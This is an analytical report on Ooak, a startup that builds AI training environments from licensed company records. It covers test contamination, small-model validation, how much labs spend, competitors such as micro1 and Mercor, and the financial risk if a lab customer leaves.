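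Keeping the test companies separate from the training companies takes care. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* reserved test websites that shared no page templates or task rules with the training sites. *GraphForge* (2026) compared 39,201 training files with the 260 files in GDPval and found none in common. With company records, the lab would also have to check whether any of the companies deal with each other. If the wholesaler were in the training set and its lamp maker in the test set, the model would already have seen half of their correspondence. Ideally, the test records would also not have gone through Ooak's de-identification, since the model trained on real records could benefit from its familiarity with Ooak's formats.

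The test would need about 1,400 independent tasks for each model to reliably tell a 35% pass rate from a 30% one. Giving both models the same tasks reduces that number, but tasks from the same company tend to resemble each other, which increases it.

A lab deciding what to buy should then repeat the comparison with equal budgets. Suppose a task costs $1,000 to write and check, and Ooak pays $250,000 for records that yield 100 tasks. Each real task then costs $3,500, before any profit for Ooak. For the $350,000 that 100 real tasks cost, the lab could have 350 invented ones. Training on real tasks might therefore work better than training on the same number of invented tasks, but worse than training on all the invented tasks the same money would buy. Selling the same environment to several labs would spread the licence fee among them and make real tasks more competitive.

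### Ooak's test with small models

Ooak uses a cheaper check. It trains a small model on a set of records and sees whether the model's scores improve. Vouteau didn't tell Shao which tests or training method Ooak uses. If the test tasks come from the same supplier as the training tasks, a higher score could just mean that the model has learned who approves orders there.

Even a fair test on a small model can wrongly predict how training will affect a large one. In Jeong and Yoon's results, training raised the small model's AIME score by 10.1 points and the larger one's by only 0.9, because the larger model already scored 91.0. But on BFCL, the small model gained 1.4 points and the larger one 11.4. In customer service management, the small model got worse and the larger one got better. Their average gains across all office workflows were almost identical, at 3.4 and 3.3 points, so a small model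 may be a better guide to a broad collection of tasks than to a specialised one.

By the formula for mixed groups, a small model that passes a task 1% of the time would get both passes and failures in only 8% of its groups, and it would learn nothing from the rest. A larger model that passes 40% of the time would get mixed results in 98% of groups. If Ooak tests records on a small model, it could therefore reject difficult ones that a frontier lab would find very useful.

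The kind of model matters as well. In Kabra and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen models learned to search more for harder questions, but Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model of similar size, did not. A single small model could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the records.

Ooak could improve the check by training models of two or three sizes and seeing whether the gain grows or shrinks with size. It could also run a current frontier model on the tasks without training it, which is much cheaper. If the frontier model passes nearly all of them, training it on the records would probably help little.

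A comparison with free data would be the most useful addition. Ooak could train a second copy of its small model on the same number of AgentMercury tasks, then test both copies on a company that was in neither copy's training data. If the wholesaler's records raised the score by four points and the free tasks raised it by five, Ooak would need another reason to pay $300,000 for the records. The lab should still train its own model on a sample before buying the rest.

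## Who buys the data and how long demand may last

Ooak sells to US frontier labs but won't name them. Other vendors have disclosed more about their customers, and their figures give some idea of how much labs spend on training data and how suddenly a lab can stop buying.

### What the labs spend

The best 2026 figures are for Mercor, which began as a hiring tool and now pays lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write training tasks and judge models' answers. It earned $614 million in revenue in the first half of the year. About 91% of that came from companies that develop large AI models, according to a Chinese summary of an article in The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Labs therefore paid Mercor about $559 million in six months. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking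 Machines Lab.

By June, Mercor's annualised revenue was $2 billion, or about $1.8 billion from labs if their share was still 91%. Handshake's is nearly $1 billion, and micro1's was $500 million in August. Surge AI's was probably close to $1 billion in January, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Adding Ooak, AfterQuery and Halluminate brings the total to roughly $4.5 billion a year. These figures come from different months and include revenue from some customers that aren't labs, but many vendors are missing, so the labs' spending could well be higher. Ooak's $100 million would be about 2% of the total, most of which pays for experts' time.

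No lab appears to have published what it spends on training environments alone. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing, a venture capital firm, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions of dollars a year under its 2025 contracts, and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would bring the total to $450 million, less than half of $1 billion. Wing counted only environments for coding and computer use, which may explain part of the gap. Both figures are too old to show what Anthropic spends today.

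Labs could easily afford to spend more. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, an environment budget of $1 billion a year would equal less than 6% of its computing bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same filing, counted $131 billion on hand. If the records don't improve its models, or if it finds something better, a lab this rich will stop buying from Ooak long before it runs out of money.

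Ooak's contracts must be large by the standards of this market. Barber and Denain's interviewees said contracts for environments were often worth six or seven figures a quarter. If Ooak's $100 million run rate came equally from the three frontier labs it had under contract in the summer, each would pay about $8.3 million a quarter, close to the top of that range. This is possible because the market has grown since those interviews, but Ooak may also have gained customers.

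In January, Kourabi and Patel believed that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer, and that it wanted many interchangeable vendors to bring prices down. OpenAI used fewer vendors but spent more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, separate research teams chose their own environments. Ooak would be safer selling to OpenAI than to Anthropic because it would be one of fewer vendors, at least until OpenAI decided to do the work itself.

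Chinese labs also buy data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, though this includes much more than environments. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese customers. But such sales are politically risky. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, argued that vendors shouldn't hold American government contracts while helping Chinese companies that the Pentagon has blacklisted, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). Only about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue came from China, so it could give up that business with little loss. For Ooak, Chinese labs would be a poor replacement for a lost American customer,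 because its other American customers might object and suppliers might not want their records sent to China.

### Better-funded competitors

| Company | Latest capital | What it sells to labs |
|---|---|---|
| Ooak | $3.7 million, September 2026 | Environments built from licensed records |
| Halluminate | $30 million, announced in October 2026 | Environments for financial work |
| micro1 | $1 billion to spend on company data, announced in October 2026 | Experts' work, and environments built from company records |
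| Mercor | $750 million, November 2026 | Experts' work, evaluations and environments |

Micro1 is the most direct threat to Ooak. It plans to spend its $1 billion on company data within 12 months, and Constantin reports that Citi and Hercules Capital are providing the money. At $300,000 per company, micro1 could license the records of more than 3,000 companies, compared with Ooak's 70. The $1 billion is twice micro1's gross run rate in August, so micro1 will need to sell far more than it does now or sell the same records several times. If it spends even half the money, Ooak will probably have to pay more for records.

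Mercor is moving into the other parts of Ooak's business. In July it bought Deeptune, a New York startup that had spent two years making working copies of hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on. Deeptune had raised $43 million four months earlier. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, put personal money into that round and later said a future purchase was "in a lot of ways the main motivation" for investing, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026). The price is not public. Mercor was already a Deeptune customer. It also approaches companies for their records, as it did with Warmly.

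Butcher reports that Vouteau wants Ooak to stand out by "owning the entire data value chain", from acquiring records to mapping how a company works. Micro1 now also acquires company records, removes identities from them and builds environments, so Ooak will have to do this work better or more cheaply than a competitor with far more money.

Halluminate competes by simulating only financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says four of the top five American labs with closed models pay for its simulations. AfterQuery sells specialist training data. Investors are also backing other data companies. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) reports that Snorkel AI, which used to sell labelling tools and now sells finished datasets, tripled its valuation in a year to more than $3.5 billion while its revenue grew 18-fold.

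The labs themselves are competitors when they buy material directly, as Google did from Spirit Airlines and OpenAI did from Visely.

### Vouteau's case for lasting demand

Vouteau told Shao that the frontier labs' models have converged in performance and that training data will decide which labs pull ahead. The models have converged only partly on office work. The four large models that Zhu and colleagues compared were almost level on GDPval but far apart on JobBench.

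There is better evidence that later training matters. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for its flagship models from o1 to the GPT-5 series, so about 18 months of improvement came from training added on top. But that training used more computing power as well as more tasks, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

If data does decide which lab wins, a lab that wants an advantage needs an exclusive deal, because an environment sold to three labs can't give any of them an advantage over the other two. The lab would pay four to five times as much for exclusivity. If an environment costs $1 million on non-exclusive terms, Ooak would earn $3 million by selling it to three labs and $4 million to $5 million by selling it exclusively to one. The exclusive sale would bring in more, but Ooak would depend more on a single customer and couldn't resell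 the environment.

As Vouteau also argues, much of Ooak's work comes after a supplier signs, which makes Ooak more than a broker. Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks, and one founder said it was what limited their revenue. Mercor already had plenty of money and engineers when it decided to buy Deeptune, which also suggests that environments take time to build well. But Ooak had three people in June. If it could learn to do this work and reach a $100 million run rate within about six months, a well-funded competitor could probably catch up quickly.

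Vouteau also expects demand to broaden as training gets easier and more companies want their own models. Mercor is betting on the same trend. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes companies taking a capable open model and training it further for a fraction of what a frontier lab spends. The AI coding company Cursor already trains competitive models this way, using data from its own users. So far, though, these buyers account for little of the market. Customers other than developers of large models provided at most 9% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $55 million. Mercor forecasts that AI startups and large companies will bring in more revenue than developers of large models by 2028, but it made that forecast in material shown to investors.

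These new customers may also want something different from Ooak. A bank that trains an agent to handle its own loan applications needs its own records, because another bank's approval rules would not apply. It might pay Ooak to clean those records and build an environment from them, but would have less use for a lighting wholesaler's email. Vouteau seems to have this in mind, since he told Butcher he envisages businesses continually improving their own AI systems with their own data. Ooak would then pay no licence fees, but it would be selling a service to hundreds of cautious companies instead of datasets to a few labs that want them quickly.

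### The case for a bubble

Critics of the market argue that almost anyone can become a data broker. By January, more than 35 companies were selling training environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers, according to Kourabi and Patel. Anthropic encourages new vendors by giving them their first contract and sometimes advice. Investors cover part of the vendors' costs, so labs can buy environments for less than they cost to produce. This hurts a vendor like Ooak, which has to fund itself from its earnings. To keep competitors out, Ooak would need things they can't quickly reproduce, such as exclusive rights to unusual records or several years without a leak.

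Another argument is that labs will need fewer examples as models get better at applying what they have learned. Mehta and colleagues' model improved on unfamiliar tasks after training in one invented shop. Labs can also reuse environments. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies at about $20,000 each, which would come to $6 million for 300. Kourabi and Patel describe these as one-time purchases that OpenAI keeps for future models.

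Yet better models also make old environments too easy. Wu estimates that the complexity of Halluminate's environments has to double about every six to eight months to keep improving frontier models. That is a 2.8- to 4-fold increase per year. Wu has an obvious interest in this estimate, but Halluminate's August benchmark supports part of it. It tested seven frontier models on 88 tasks based on real company acquisitions, and the best averaged 51%. Agents often relied on information that a later email had replaced, a mistake that untidy company records could help correct. Demand can therefore continue even if each skill needs fewer examples. The vendor's costs will rise too, and Ooak's older environments may lose value before it has sold them to many labs.

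Labs could also make their own environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs were doing "substantially more" of the work internally, which saves them the vendor's margin and hides their training priorities. OpenAI was building its own team to produce human data, and xAI has hired tutors directly since it started. Google already owns the email, document and spreadsheet programs that others have to copy. This hasn't yet reduced outside purchases overall, since Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier. Vendors are also better suited than labs to arranging many small licences. Google could justify months of court hearings to get Spirit's 100 million emails, but it probably wouldn't put the same effort into licensing records from each of 200 wholesalers and law firms.

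AI-generated environments like Jeong and Yoon's are the more serious alternative because they are free, so Ooak has to show that its records are worth paying for. Labs are also checking what they buy more carefully. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the data industry, reports that model developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy. They run ablations, training a model with and without a dataset to see what it contributes, and they blacklist vendors whose data is messy. Labs have good reason to check, since the same article puts the price of one complete record of a piece of work at up to about 10,000 yuan, or roughly $1,500.

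More testing would help Ooak if its records are as useful as it believes, but it would hurt vendors that grew mainly because labs were buying everything on offer. The evidence points more to weaker vendors being forced out than to a collapse in the labs' spending, though a small vendor could fail in either case.

### Vendors that lost a large customer

In January 2024 Google told Appen it was ending their contract, and the work stopped in March. Appen told the Australian stock exchange that it had received no warning. Google had provided about $83 million of Appen's $273 million revenue in 2023, or 30%. Appen's revenue fell by only about 14% in 2024, because work for other customers made up some of the loss.

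Scale AI, one of the labs' largest data contractors, lost several customers at once. Kourabi and Patel put its 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion. After Meta bought almost half of the company in June 2025, several other labs mostly stopped using it because they didn't want a competitor to see what data they were ordering. Reuters reported at the time that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. The full effect on Scale's revenue is not public.

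The labs that left Scale moved their orders to companies such as Surge AI and Mercor, so Scale lost business even though the market grew. Ooak could lose customers for the same reason if a lab bought a large stake in it. Meta board member Charlie Songhurst has made a small personal investment in Ooak, which gives Meta far less access than a large stake would, though another lab might still ask what Songhurst can see.

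Mercor's case is closer to Ooak's biggest danger. In March 2026 attackers broke into Mercor through another company's software. Huxiu reports that four terabytes of data leaked and that Mercor faces a class action. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) treats this as lost business. Even so, Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June, because growth in orders from other labs more than made up for the loss of Meta's.

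Ooak could not count on the same luck, because Mercor had several other large customers and was growing in a strong market. A leak at Ooak would also expose its suppliers' emails, so Ooak could lose suppliers and labs at the same time.

### If one of three buyers leaves

Suppose Ooak earns $100 million a year from three labs, each paying $33.3 million, and one leaves. Its run rate would fall to $66.7 million. One month after the lab left, the public figure would still be $83.3 million, because it averages two months.

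Ooak's costs would fall much less. The amounts here are invented, but they are based on its plans for 2027 to sign 130 more suppliers and grow from 30 employees to 100.

| | Three labs | Two labs |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $66.7 million |
| 130 new licences at $300,000 | $39 million | $39 million |
| An average of 65 employees at $200,000 | $13 million | $13 million |
| Computing, freelancers and support, $8 million per lab | $24 million | $16 million |
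| Profit or loss | $24 million profit | $1.3 million loss |

Losing a third of the revenue wipes out the profit. The two remaining labs might also realise how much Ooak now needs them and ask for a discount. If each got 10% off, revenue would drop to $60 million and the loss would grow to $8 million.

Assuming equal shares is fairly generous to Ooak. If one lab provided 60% of the revenue, losing it would cut the run rate to $40 million. But Ooak could respond by signing fewer suppliers and hiring more slowly. Dropping half of the new licences would save $19.5 million and restore a profit in the two-lab case, provided Ooak hadn't already signed them. Its exposure therefore depends on how far ahead of its sales it commits to suppliers, which outsiders can't see.

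### Growing on revenue, debt or investors' money

Ooak pays for its growth from sales, so its founders keep control and the company has no large loan to repay. Ooak must also find paying customers before it spends much, which is a useful discipline in a market where many competitors are subsidised.

But Ooak may have very little cash in reserve. In the example, licences and wages come to $52 million a year, or about $4.3 million a month. If all three labs paused their orders, the $3.7 million seed round would cover less than a month of these costs, and Ooak has presumably spent some of it. Even one lab paying 60 days late could leave Ooak short of cash.

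Micro1 can buy records well before it has buyers for them. Much of the $1 billion is probably debt, since Citi is a bank and Hercules Capital specialises in lending to young companies, but the terms aren't public. If a vendor borrowed $1 billion at 12% interest to buy records and sold them for $1.3 billion within a year, it would repay $1.12 billion and have $180 million left to cover the cost of building the environments. If sales were a third lower, at $867 million, it would be $253 million short even before paying for the environments. Micro1 can reduce this risk by borrowing in stages and stopping if sales disappoint.

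Unlike lenders, Mercor's investors generally can't demand their money back if sales fall. Not all of the $750 million went to the company, because it included a tender in which employees sold shares. The $20 billion valuation is ten times Mercor's annualised revenue in June. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so the valuation is about 30 times what it keeps after paying them. If growth slowed, Mercor could keep operating, but it might have to raise money at a lower valuation, which would make its employees' shares worth less.

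How a vendor raises money matters to its suppliers because a vendor that fails may still hold their records. Lenders with a claim on the vendor's assets would generally be paid before a supplier still owed a share of sales, and they might try to sell the datasets. The licence can forbid a transfer to a new owner, but a bankruptcy court may not enforce every such clause. Suppliers would be safer taking their fee upfront and requiring the vendor to delete the raw files as soon as it finishes the environment.
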